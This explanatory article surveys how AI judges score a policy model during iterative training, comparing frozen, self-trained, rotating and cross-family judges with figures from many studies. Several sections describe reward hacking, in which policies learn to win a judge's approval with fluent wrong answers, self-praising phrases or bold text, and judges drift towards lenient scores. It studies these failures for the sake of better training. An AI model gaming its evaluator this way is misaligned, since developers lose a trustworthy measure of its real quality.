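# Frozen, rotating and cross-family AI judges in iterative training

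## How a judge steers iterative training, and how an error can settle in both models

In the last stages of training, developers shape a language model's behaviour by showing it which of its own answers are better. People used to make those comparisons, but human labels are slow and costly to collect, so developers now often use a second language model instead. The model in training is usually called the policy, and the model that scores its answers is called the judge. A judge may be an ordinary chat model with a grading prompt, or a reward model, a network trained to turn an answer into a single number.

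Training of this kind often runs in rounds. The policy writes answers, the judge scores them, an algorithm adjusts the policy, and the changed policy writes the next batch. Every judge makes mistakes, and the algorithm treats a high score given by mistake the same as a deserved one. How those mistakes develop over several rounds depends a good deal on whether the judge changes too. A frozen judge keeps the same weights and prompt throughout, while a co-evolving judge changes, either because it is the policy itself or because developers retrain it on the loop's output. When the judge co-evolves, the two models can come to make the same mistake, called a shared error, and then neither can correct the other.

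### One round

Given a prompt such as a school maths problem, the policy samples several answers, with enough randomness that they differ. The judge scores each answer or picks a winner, and an update rule then makes the favoured answers more likely. Two such rules recur in this literature.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simpler one, DPO. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For each answer, DPO computes *m*, the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under a reference copy of the model. The update minimises −log σ(β(*m*_chosen − *m*_rejected)), where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference copy. This raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and gives more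 weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but the calculation does not depend on who chose between the answers.

The other rule is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of answers to one prompt, it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge accepts six of eight answers, scoring them 1, and rejects the other two, scoring them 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets +0.58 and each rejected one −1.73. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce the accepted answers and less likely to produce the rejected ones. If one of the six accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +0.58. If the judge accepts all eight,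 every answer gets zero and the group provides no training signal, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks the share of groups with identical scores as a measure of how useful a judge is for training.

Both rules compare only answers to the same prompt, so a judge does no harm by adding the same bonus to every answer. It does harm when it gives a bonus to only some answers for a reason unrelated to quality.

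### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

To detect such a bonus, researchers need to compare the judge's scores with a gold label, the best available measure of true quality. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, the gold label is the answer key. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers use the judgments of a much stronger model instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trains smaller reward models to imitate it. This allows clean measurements, although the gold label then comes from a model too.

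The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. A typical false positive is fluent and almost right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a small policy being trained on GSM8K. The policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge, more than four times the size of the policy, scored the answer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it.

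A false-positive rate depends on both the judge and the answers it grades. It can rise while the judge's weights stay the same, because the policy has moved towards the kind of wrong answer that this judge accepts. Wang measures the rise with a "fooled fraction", which is the increase in the false-positive rate since the start of training divided by the largest possible increase. One frozen judge in these experiments accepted about 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% late in training, a fooled fraction of roughly 0.8.

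Overfitting the judge means gaining its approval without a matching gain in true quality. Many papers call this reward hacking or overoptimization, but they do not all mean the same thing by those terms. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score first rose and later fell as the policy kept optimising the imitation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves "overoptimization" for the falling part, where more of the judge's reward strictly means less of the true one. Wang's policies mostly showed no initial improvement, and acceptance rose while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or dropped. The broader definition covers both patterns and is more practical, since a developer who pays for training and gets no better answers already has a problem before the answers get worse.

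How much room a policy has for this depends on how often it is wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy as

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-rejection rate,

where the false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that the judge turns down. The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. A policy that is right 95% of the time can mislead its judge on at most one answer in twenty, however gullible the judge, while a policy that is right 20% of the time has most of the scale to play with.

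### One model in both roles

A policy that grades itself is the purest case of a co-evolving judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid using a frozen reward model, which they saw as a bottleneck because it cannot improve as the policy does. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, from 0 to 5, on a rubric covering qualities such as relevance and clarity. They averaged the three scores and used the best and worst answers as a DPO pair, unless the two had tied. The first self-scored round used 3,964 pairs and the next used 6,942.

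The hope was for "a kind of virtuous circle" in which a model that got better at following instructions would also get better at following the instruction to grade, and so would produce better training data. Over the self-scored rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%.

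That last figure carries much of the argument for self-judging, and it is thinner than it looks. A version of the model without the grading examples had agreed with people 65.1% of the time, so most of the improvement came from data that Yuan and colleagues had filtered against human rankings, and only 3 points from the loop. They also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers that people had written. A judge can get better on those and worse on the answers its own policy has just learned to produce, which are the only ones that matter for the next round. Meanwhile the policy's answers grew 2.3 times longer. Yuan and colleagues flagged the length themselves, noting that longer answers tend to get higher marks, and left open whether reward hacking could occur in their setup. (Meta-Rewarding, a successor, had the model grade its own grading as well.)

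Zhou ran a similar loop on GSM8K problems, using an answer key to check the judge's verdicts. A Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters judged its own answers without seeing the key and trained on the verdicts with DPO. Its pass rate under its own judging rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the key, using the same algorithm and data, the pass rate was no longer inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation, not DPO. These results came from a harsh setting, in which Zhou suppressed step-by-step reasoning to keep the model's accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, and accuracy at 0.84 before training, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was under 0.09.

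*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also makes a mathematical case for the virtuous circle. It proves that the effect of a poor starting point shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds. In the paper's model, the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the policy already gives it, and an update fails when the policy puts no more than half its probability on its most likely answer. A policy that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success by that standard, so the theorem guarantees only that the model's answers will become consistent.

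### A shared error that grows, and a fixed error that the policy learns

Two different things can go wrong in these loops, and papers often report them under one name.

A shared error can grow because the judge and policy change together. If they share one set of weights, an update based on a bad verdict also changes the next verdict. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines a stark case in which the majority answer among the policy's samples serves as the answer key. Suppose 70% of the samples agree on a wrong answer, 20% are right and the rest are scattered. The majority rule rewards the 70% and not the 20%, so nine samples in ten get the wrong reward. As the policy grows more confident in the mistake, the reward becomes even less accurate. In the paper's training runs, errors accumulated and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers, which did more damage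 than failing to reward right ones.

A policy can also overfit a frozen judge. The judge's error stays the same, but the policy learns to produce more of whatever triggers it. The Qwen team's report *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how a policy can learn to insert self-praising phrases into its output because they raise the judge's score.

Self-judging loops can suffer from both problems at once. Zhou rescored the policy's wrong answers using the judge's weights from before any training, and the false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Since that judge had not changed, the wrong answers must have become more convincing.

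Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts for three rounds, using the model's own verdicts as labels and GPT-5 as the gold standard. In the first round only, they flipped a set share of the correct labels. Two copies of the model received this same damaged update. After that, one copy kept judging its own answers with its current weights, while a saved copy of the starting model judged the other's. When the damaged labels agreed with GPT-5 72.1% of the time, the self-judging copy lost a further 12.8 points of answer quality by the third round, and the copy with the frozen judge lost 0.1. When agreement was 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points.

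This is the clearest evidence that updating the judge during training can turn a one-off error into a lasting one. However, the comparison somewhat favors the frozen judge, because the saved judge never took the damaged update and so its labels returned to their original quality from the second round on. A frozen judge would repeat in every round any error it had from the outset, but the experiment adds no such error. Self-judging also worked when no labels were flipped. The judge agreed with GPT-5 84.8% of the time at the start, and the self-judging model's answers and verdicts both improved over three rounds.

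Other results also suggest that runaway growth happens only under particular conditions. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and then trained each generation on the output of the last. Under DPO, with the newer model's answers always chosen over the original model's, traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous weights, but mostly held steady or faded when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The preference for newer answers was built in and no judge was involved, so the finding concerns how a bias accumulates, not how a judge acquires one. In robotics, *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) reports that freezing a success classifier before the loop, instead of refreshing it on its own labels, changed 7 of 114 decisions about whether to keep a new policy but did not change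 any run's final choice.

### A toy model of a growing bias

A small calculation illustrates how the two failures differ in speed. Its numbers aren't fitted to data, and it leaves out nearly everything about real training.

Pick a feature that adds nothing to an answer's quality, such as bold type. The choice is not far-fetched. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which two language models, after DPO on a reward model's labels, wrote longer answers with more bold text and more paragraph breaks. Suppose a share *r* of the policy's answers contain the feature, and the policy writes two answers per prompt. If both have it, or neither does, the judge's choice carries no information about it. The two answers differ with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), and in those mixed pairs the judge picks the one with the feature with probability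 *q*. An indifferent judge has *q* = 0.5. Over all pairs, the feature is then more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones by

2*r*(1 − *r*)(2*q* − 1).

If each round raises *r* by exactly that amount, and *r* starts at 0.30 with a mild lean of *q* = 0.60, the first round adds 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.084.

A frozen judge keeps *q* at 0.60. For a judge that trains on its own verdicts, we assume *q* rises after each round by *q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1). This is the increase that results if the judge gives three verdicts on the same mixed pair and is then trained until it gives the majority verdict as often as the majority did, which makes the new value 3*q*² − 2*q*³. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes the same effect in policies that train on agreement among their own answers, which collapse onto whatever answer was in the majority at the start unless something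 counteracts it.

| After round | Share *r*, frozen judge | Share *r*, self-trained judge | Self-trained judge's *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The two columns for *r* agree after one round, since the judge has not yet had a chance to change, and then they separate. After three rounds the feature appears in about 58% of answers under the frozen judge and 74% under the self-trained one. But the frozen column keeps climbing too, and passes 90% in the eighth round. Any fixed *q* above 0.5 eventually takes *r* to 1. Freezing the judge slows the drift and does not stop it. (The formula gives out in the fifth round of the self-trained run, where it pushes *r* above 1, so it is no use for forecasting. It also ignores the reference copy that holds a DPO policy back, and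 the developer who notices that everything is in bold.)

The rule for *q* is symmetric, so self-training strengthens whatever lean the judge already has. It drives a judge that starts at 0.40 towards 0 and leaves one that starts at exactly 0.50 unchanged. If the judge favours a feature that makes answers better, such as checking the final sum, instead of bold type, the same equations describe the self-reinforcing improvement that Yuan and colleagues hoped for. Similarly, in controlled experiments by Tan and colleagues, tying the reward more closely to the policy's own predictions strengthened the correct updates where the majority answer was right and the wrong updates where it was wrong. Much of the disagreement about co-evolving judges therefore comes down to how often the judge prefers the better of the policy's current answers.

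### Three defences and a rival view

One defence is to freeze the judge and take it from outside the loop, so that it is not derived from the policy or the policy's starting checkpoint. Freezing the judge prevents its mistakes from growing, and an outside judge may not share the policy's mistakes. A second defence is judge rotation, which replaces the judge between rounds so that the policy has less time to learn any one judge's weaknesses. In the toy model, a round under a judge with *q* = 0.60 followed by a round under one with *q* = 0.40 leaves *r* at 0.29, almost where it began. If the replacement also has *q* = 0.60, rotation has no benefit. The third defence uses labels from judges of different model families (different developers' lines of models), often as a panel that scores the same answers. Like rotation, it depends on the judges having different biases.

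The opposing view is that a judge becomes outdated once it stops learning. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may not be good enough for the current policy, and explored retraining it on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% of older data. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, the judge inside the loop was reliable on the data it had learned from but became less reliable as the policy moved away from that data. *VeriFine* (2026), on reasoning for embodied systems such as robots, refined the judge and policy together for three rounds, and the policy's reasoning score rose from 60.56 to 71.61 according to a fixed evaluator that had reference answers. The toy judge trains only on its own verdicts, but *VeriFine* also looked for errors in its judge's assessments each round and recalibrated the judge on them.

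## The case for a frozen outside judge

The case for freezing a judge is that its flaws stay the same, which makes them easier to manage than flaws that change. If a frozen judge overrates certain answers in bold type in the first round, it will still overrate them in the tenth, however many the policy has written by then. A developer who finds the flaw can write a rule against it, and the rule will still apply in the next round. A judge that learns from the loop needs to be inspected again each round, because it may have learned the policy's mistakes, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with corrupted labels.

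### A reward that stays still

Freezing the judge also makes scores comparable between rounds. When the judge changes along with the policy, a rise in the average score has two possible sources:

rise in average score = (old judge on new answers − old judge on old answers) + (new judge on new answers − old judge on new answers).

The first bracket measures how much the policy changed, judged by a constant standard. The second measures how much the judge's scores changed on the same answers, which is zero when the judge is frozen. A rising score then means that the policy is producing more of what the judge rewards, but the developer still needs a gold label to find out whether that is quality or a superficial feature such as bold type.

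In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue explicitly for a stationary reward, meaning one that stays the same while the policy trains. They train chemistry models on tasks that run in two directions, such as predicting a reaction's product and working back from a product to its ingredients. The policy translates in one direction, and its reward is the log-probability that a copy of the model with fixed weights gives to the original input after seeing the policy's output. The reward is therefore higher when the input is easier to recover from the output.

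If the copy's weights also changed, the same output could earn a different reward from one update to the next. Kong and colleagues argue that this would make it harder to tell which of the policy's choices had earned the reward, and could keep training from converging. They also treat the frozen copy as an experimental control. If only the policy changes, any improvement must come from adapting to the round-trip test. If both models changed, they could instead adapt to each other and, in the extreme case, settle on a notation that is easy to decode but chemically meaningless.

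The argument is plausible but untested, since Kong and colleagues never trained against a judge that changed during policy updates. Their iterative variant also narrows the argument. At the end of each phase, the trained weights become the starting point for both the next policy and the next frozen judge, and the two directions swap. Performance on reaction tasks improved in both directions over four repetitions, so keeping the reward fixed within each phase was enough. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the same compromise in robotics. In one system it covers, refitting the reward model between rounds raised success rates on two real-robot tasks by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with keeping it fixed.

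Stationarity is therefore a reason to keep the judge fixed during policy updates, but it matters less for changes between rounds. The more serious worry about changing the judge between rounds is what it learns from. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) considers a judge that learns to tell the policy's answers from a teacher model's. If the judge trains only on the latest policy's answers, it can forget a failure that no longer appears in them, even though the policy could produce it again. To prevent this, the paper keeps a pool of earlier comparisons. A frozen judge avoids such forgetting but can't learn about new failures, and in *J-Zero* (2026) progress stalled once the policy reached its frozen judge's ceiling.

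The chemistry experiments also had a fixable flaw. When working back from a product to its ingredients, a policy can earn a high reward by repeating the product, because the product is easy to recover from a copy of itself. Without a check that the output parsed as valid, distinct chemicals, the policy's share of exactly correct answers fell from 0.311 before this training to 0.157. With the check, it rose to 0.323. The judge was frozen in both cases, so the protection came from the check.

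### Three properties of a frozen outside judge

A frozen outside judge has three properties: its weights do not change, it has never trained on the loop's output, and its lineage is separate from the policy's. A judge can have any one of these without the other two.

| Judge | Weights unchanged | Never trained on the loop's output | Separate lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that grades itself | No | No | No |
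| Copy of the policy, refreshed after each phase | Within a phase | Only in the first phase | No |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate reward model, retrained in the loop | No | No | Yes |
| Outside model that its provider updates | No | Usually | Yes |
| Outside model with a stored copy of its weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Freezing a judge's weights keeps its standard from drifting, and keeping the loop's output out of its training keeps it from learning the policy's new mistakes. The two usually go together, but freezing a judge doesn't remove what it has already learned. If Zhu and colleagues had saved their judge one round later, after the damaged update, freezing it would have preserved the damage.

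If a policy has learned a formula incorrectly, a frozen copy of it will probably accept the same wrong formula, since freezing a judge doesn't correct the mistakes it started with. A judge from a different model family is more likely to catch the error, although models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge and compared it with larger outside models. The judge checks an answer against a list of written criteria, and the method traces each favourable verdict back to the words that contributed most to it. Before training, the policy, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 32.2 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. It scored 44.5 after training with the frozen copy, 45.9 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge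 and 43.7 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. Across four sets of medical and scientific questions, no outside judge beat the copy by more than 1.8 points.

That is a good result for a judge that costs so little, but the written criteria probably helped. A judge that only has to check whether an answer mentions a drug interaction needs less medical knowledge than one that has to think of the interaction itself. Average scores also cannot reveal whether the policy kept the particular mistakes that its copy shares. (The main test grader was itself a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which if anything should have favoured the Qwen3 judge.)

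The terminology here is misleading. Zhang and colleagues call their arrangement self-judging, and *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of its base model as the judge in a baseline adapted from Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method. In the original method, the judge changed every round, so results for one arrangement do not carry over to the other.

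A judge that shares the policy's lineage can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. Kim and Choi (2026) found this with very small models in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their policies wrote only lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the policy's own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to favour one animal, and the reward was the log-probability it gave each list. They compared paired runs whose judges favoured different animals. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the policies' preferences moved towards their own judges' animals, although the rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. The shifts were small, with a mid-sized one changing the relative likelihood of the two names by about 7% between the paired runs.

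Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any set-up with a judge from the other model family. They also found none when they retested eight of the successful set-ups with 8-billion-parameter judges, including judges from the policy's own family. Their explanation is that a trait passes only if the lists the judge favours also shift this particular policy's preferences. They argue that two models built from the same weights are much more likely to match this way, which would make sharing a checkpoint more important than sharing a family.

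The experiment differs from ordinary judging because the reward was a likelihood, not a verdict on quality. An unmodified copy also has no trait that the policy lacks. The risk arises when someone prompts or fine-tunes the copy, as people usually do to turn a model into a judge. In a follow-up with judges made to like rude, harsh or persuasive replies, those preferences affected the policy's answers in four of twelve set-ups.

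### How one co-trained judge drifted

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) documents the kind of drift that freezing the judge prevents. A single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered prompts, scored its own answers out of 5 and, as a "meta-judge", compared pairs of its own judgments to decide which was more accurate. In each of four rounds, it wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times. The first two rounds trained it on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments, and the last two only on pairs of answers. To keep answers from growing longer, the procedure chose the shortest of the high-scoring ones as the preferred answer.

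On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 25.5% before the first round to 39.4% after the fourth. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%.

Meanwhile, the judge began giving higher scores. Successive versions of it scored answers from the original, untrained model, and the mean rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 within two rounds. The answers came from the same model each time, so the whole rise belongs in the second bracket of the equation above. The meta-judge appears to have caused it. After one round of training, the meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%, and the judge learned from those choices to give higher scores. The meta-judge's position bias also grew. It picked the first judgment 68.1% of the time, up from 43.9%, and 87.8% of the time when the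 two judgments gave the same score.

This did less damage than one might expect, because DPO uses only the order of the scores. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 about which of two answers was better rose from 51.5% before the first round to 57.4% after the fourth, though on only 170 pairs. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds. The main harm came from scores crowding at the top of the scale, which left the judge little room to separate good answers from better ones. The paper also names position bias as an obstacle to further progress in the third round. The policy was improving, but a developer who measured progress by the average score would have been badly misled.

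### Outside judges can be worse

In the same paper, an outside judge did worse than the self-judge. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model more than four times the policy's size, replaced the policy in selecting answer pairs for the first round. The win rate was 24.63%, compared with 27.85% with the self-judge, and was slightly below where the policy had started. The paper suggests that the reward model's preference for long answers may have been responsible. SPPO, a similar iterative method that started from the same Llama model, came much closer to self-judging with an outside reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. It reached 38.77%, just short of the 39.44% from four rounds of Meta-Rewarding.

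A year later, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a longer comparison in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds of 4,000 prompts with each of four sources of preference labels. The first was Skywork, an outside reward model. The second was the policy with a grading prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' work. The third was the policy's implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio *m* from DPO. The fourth was their own method, which trains the policy's prompted verdicts and implicit rewards to agree, and updates the policy only on pairs where they do. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

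| Source of labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with a grading prompt | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Policy's implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Outside reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| Policy's two signals, trained to agree | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

The outside judge clearly beat the policy when the policy was given a grading prompt, but this was a weak baseline. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the prompted policy, Mistral-7B, was right about half the time, no better than chance. A better method of extracting the policy's own preferences put the policy 9 points ahead of the outside judge.

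That gap also reflects differences other than whether the judge was inside or outside. The winning method refreshed its labels at every training step, combined several grading prompts and penalised length, while the outside model labelled each round's pairs once, without the combined prompts or the length penalty. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the outside model also did worse because it had been trained on other models' answers and the policy's answers were unfamiliar to it.

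An outside judge can still make frequent errors, and one with a strong bias toward long answers can give a worse training signal than the policy would by judging itself. A developer should therefore measure a judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers before freezing it, because a frozen judge keeps whatever errors it has.

### Keeping a frozen judge frozen

Many developers access their judge through a provider's service and don't have its weights. The provider can update the model without changing its name, or withdraw it, so a supposedly frozen judge can change even if the developers do nothing.

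In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) report that their judge changed versions during their research. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. They used version 1.13.0 to train Llama policies and version 1.14.0 to train Qwen policies, so a difference between the two sets of results could come from the policy or the judge. To compare the versions, they rescored all 4,324 answers from their earlier checks with the new one, which cost $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of answers, depending on the dataset. On one set of 267 harmful answers, the old version confidently passed 30 and the new one passed 29.

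This is a single case, and the change was mild and had a visible version number. Even so, 99% agreement is less reassuring in training than in ordinary use. Training pushes a policy towards whatever the judge overrates, so the 1% of answers on which the versions differ could become much more common in its output. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that, besides rescoring after an update, researchers check that any confidence threshold still meets its accuracy target and repeat the tests on policies trained with the new version. If a different judge replaces the old one, they recommend repeating the whole validation, including a human audit.

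The safest way to keep a judge fixed is to use a model with downloadable weights, store the exact weights file and the software used to run it, and record the numerical precision. With a hosted model, the best substitute is a dated snapshot, such as the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini that Lee and colleagues specified for their second judge. A snapshot prevents silent updates as long as the provider keeps it unchanged, but the provider can still withdraw it.

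To keep a judge fixed, a developer has to hold constant not only its weights but also the full grading prompt, including any rubric and reference material, and the decoding settings, which control the randomness of its output. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) sets the temperature, the main control on randomness, to 0.1. It also requires the judge to return its scores in a fixed format and gives a reward of zero when the judge's output does not comply. A low temperature reduces the variation between repeated verdicts but may not remove it, so a developer who averages several verdicts should keep their number constant too.

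The rule that converts the judge's output into a reward needs the same care. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probabilities directly as the reward, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, according to their main reference judge. When they rounded the probabilities to 0 or 1, without changing the judge's weights or question, that share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs.

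Rescoring a fixed set of answers before each round will catch many accidental changes in the judge. *Meta-Rewarding* used essentially this method to show that its judge scored more leniently as training went on. The set should include some of the policy's latest answers with their original scores, because changes in the judge matter most on those answers and a set collected before training may contain nothing like them.

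## The case for a judge that is retrained with the policy

A frozen judge can't learn to catch the errors it misses at the start of training. If it can't tell a complete proof from one that skips a case, it still won't be able to in the tenth round, when skipped cases may account for most of the policy's errors. Supporters of retraining conclude that a fixed judge limits how good the policy can get, and that the judge has to improve during training to raise that limit.

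### The ceiling argument

*J-Zero* argues that a frozen judge can push the policy only towards preferences the judge already has, and that its scores carry no information once the policy has learned those preferences. Suppose a judge reliably catches arithmetic slips but misses skipped cases. In the early rounds, the policy's answers differ mainly in their arithmetic, so the scores separate the better answers from the worse. Once the policy stops making these slips, its answers differ only in whether they cover every case, and the judge gives them all about the same high score.

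The effect of reaching a judge's ceiling depends on the update rule. Under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a group of equal scores, but scores on a continuous scale are rarely exactly equal. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it turns scores of 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80 into −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and does the same to scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. Training may well continue at full strength on differences that reflect only a slight bias toward bold type, and the policy can then easily start overfitting the judge.

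Some direct evidence suggests that a fixed standard stops being informative sooner as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the policy until the scores become uninformative, then revises the judge's rubric and repeats the cycle. The average stretch of policy training fell from 27.0 steps in the first half of the run to 21.4 in the second. However, *EvoRS* (2026) notes that scores can also bunch together because the criteria are too generic to express differences in quality. A near-perfect average also does not prove that a policy has stopped improving. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies came close to the maximum score from judges that reasoned before scoring, while their ratings from a stronger model kept rising.

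### Judges lose accuracy on newer answers

A judge can also go out of date before it reaches any ceiling, because it learned from the answers available when it was trained. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with two groups of models. The older, weaker group solved 17% to 26% of olympiad-style maths problems at the first attempt, and the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%. They paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so that a judge could not succeed by recognising a model's style. They then trained three judge models, using three training methods, on pairs from either the weaker or the stronger group.

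The table shows results for one of them, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge trained with DPO, on questions it had not seen. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer whichever order the two appear in.

| Mistral judge | Correct on weak models' answers | Correct on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on weak models' answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
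| Trained on strong models' answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

All nine judges trained on the weak group's maths answers did worse on the strong group's. The untrained judge also lost 2.7 points, presumably because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, so outdated training doesn't explain the whole loss. A fairer test keeps the answers the same and changes the judge's training. On the strong group's answers, training on up-to-date pairs added 4.4 points for this judge, and between 0.3 and 7.6 points across the nine combinations.

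The updated judge also lost only 2.3 points on the older answers, which somewhat eases the worry that a retrained judge forgets old failures. For two of the three judge models, continuing to train the old judge on newer answers worked about as well as starting again.

New questions reduced accuracy more than new answers did. The Mistral judge trained on weak answers was right 76.6% of the time on new answers to questions from its training set, and 68.6% of the time on new questions. A loop that keeps inventing tasks therefore makes its judge outdated on both questions and answers. The loss of accuracy inside a loop could be even larger, since none of the models in this study had trained against the judges.

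### How *J-Zero* retrains its judge

*J-Zero*, from August 2026, is the most direct test of the ceiling argument. A challenger model writes tasks, a solver model (the policy) answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. The challenger and solver start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each iteration has three stages, and only one model changes in each stage.

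1. The challenger trains for 5 steps. It writes tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the challenger's reward is 1 minus the judge's average score, with a penalty for near-duplicate tasks. This pushes it towards tasks that the solver handles badly.
2. The solver trains for 15 steps, using GRPO on the judge's scores. Its tasks come from a fresh pool, from which the procedure keeps those where the judge's scores vary most between the solver's answers.
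3. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to held-out tasks, minimising −log σ(*J*(better) − *J*(worse)), where *J* is its score. This raises the score of the better answer relative to the worse one.

The third stage trains the judge on pairs of answers ranked by how they were made, because a judge that ranked them itself would learn from its own mistakes. In one kind of pair, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the solver's answer ranks higher because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, the challenger splits a task into three to five easier subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the challenger combines the results. This combined answer ranks above the one the solver writes in a single attempt.

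The decomposed answers matter more for the ceiling. A judge that only compares the solver's usual answers with worse ones may never learn to recognise anything better than the usual answers. Decomposition gives the judge examples of the quality the solver should reach next.

### What retraining the judge added

The comparison below uses the 4-billion-parameter solver. Verifiable tasks, such as maths problems, have answers or instructions that can be checked. Other models grade the unverifiable tasks, such as creative writing.

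| Version | Verifiable tasks | Unverifiable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge retrained on solver-over-challenger pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Judge retrained on decomposed-answer pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge retrained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The version with a frozen judge matched the full version, which retrained its judge, for three iterations and then plateaued, while the full version was still improving at the tenth. But the frozen-judge version still achieved about four-fifths of the total gain on verifiable tasks and three-fifths on unverifiable ones. Retraining mattered more on unverifiable tasks, where developers most need a judge because there is no answer key.

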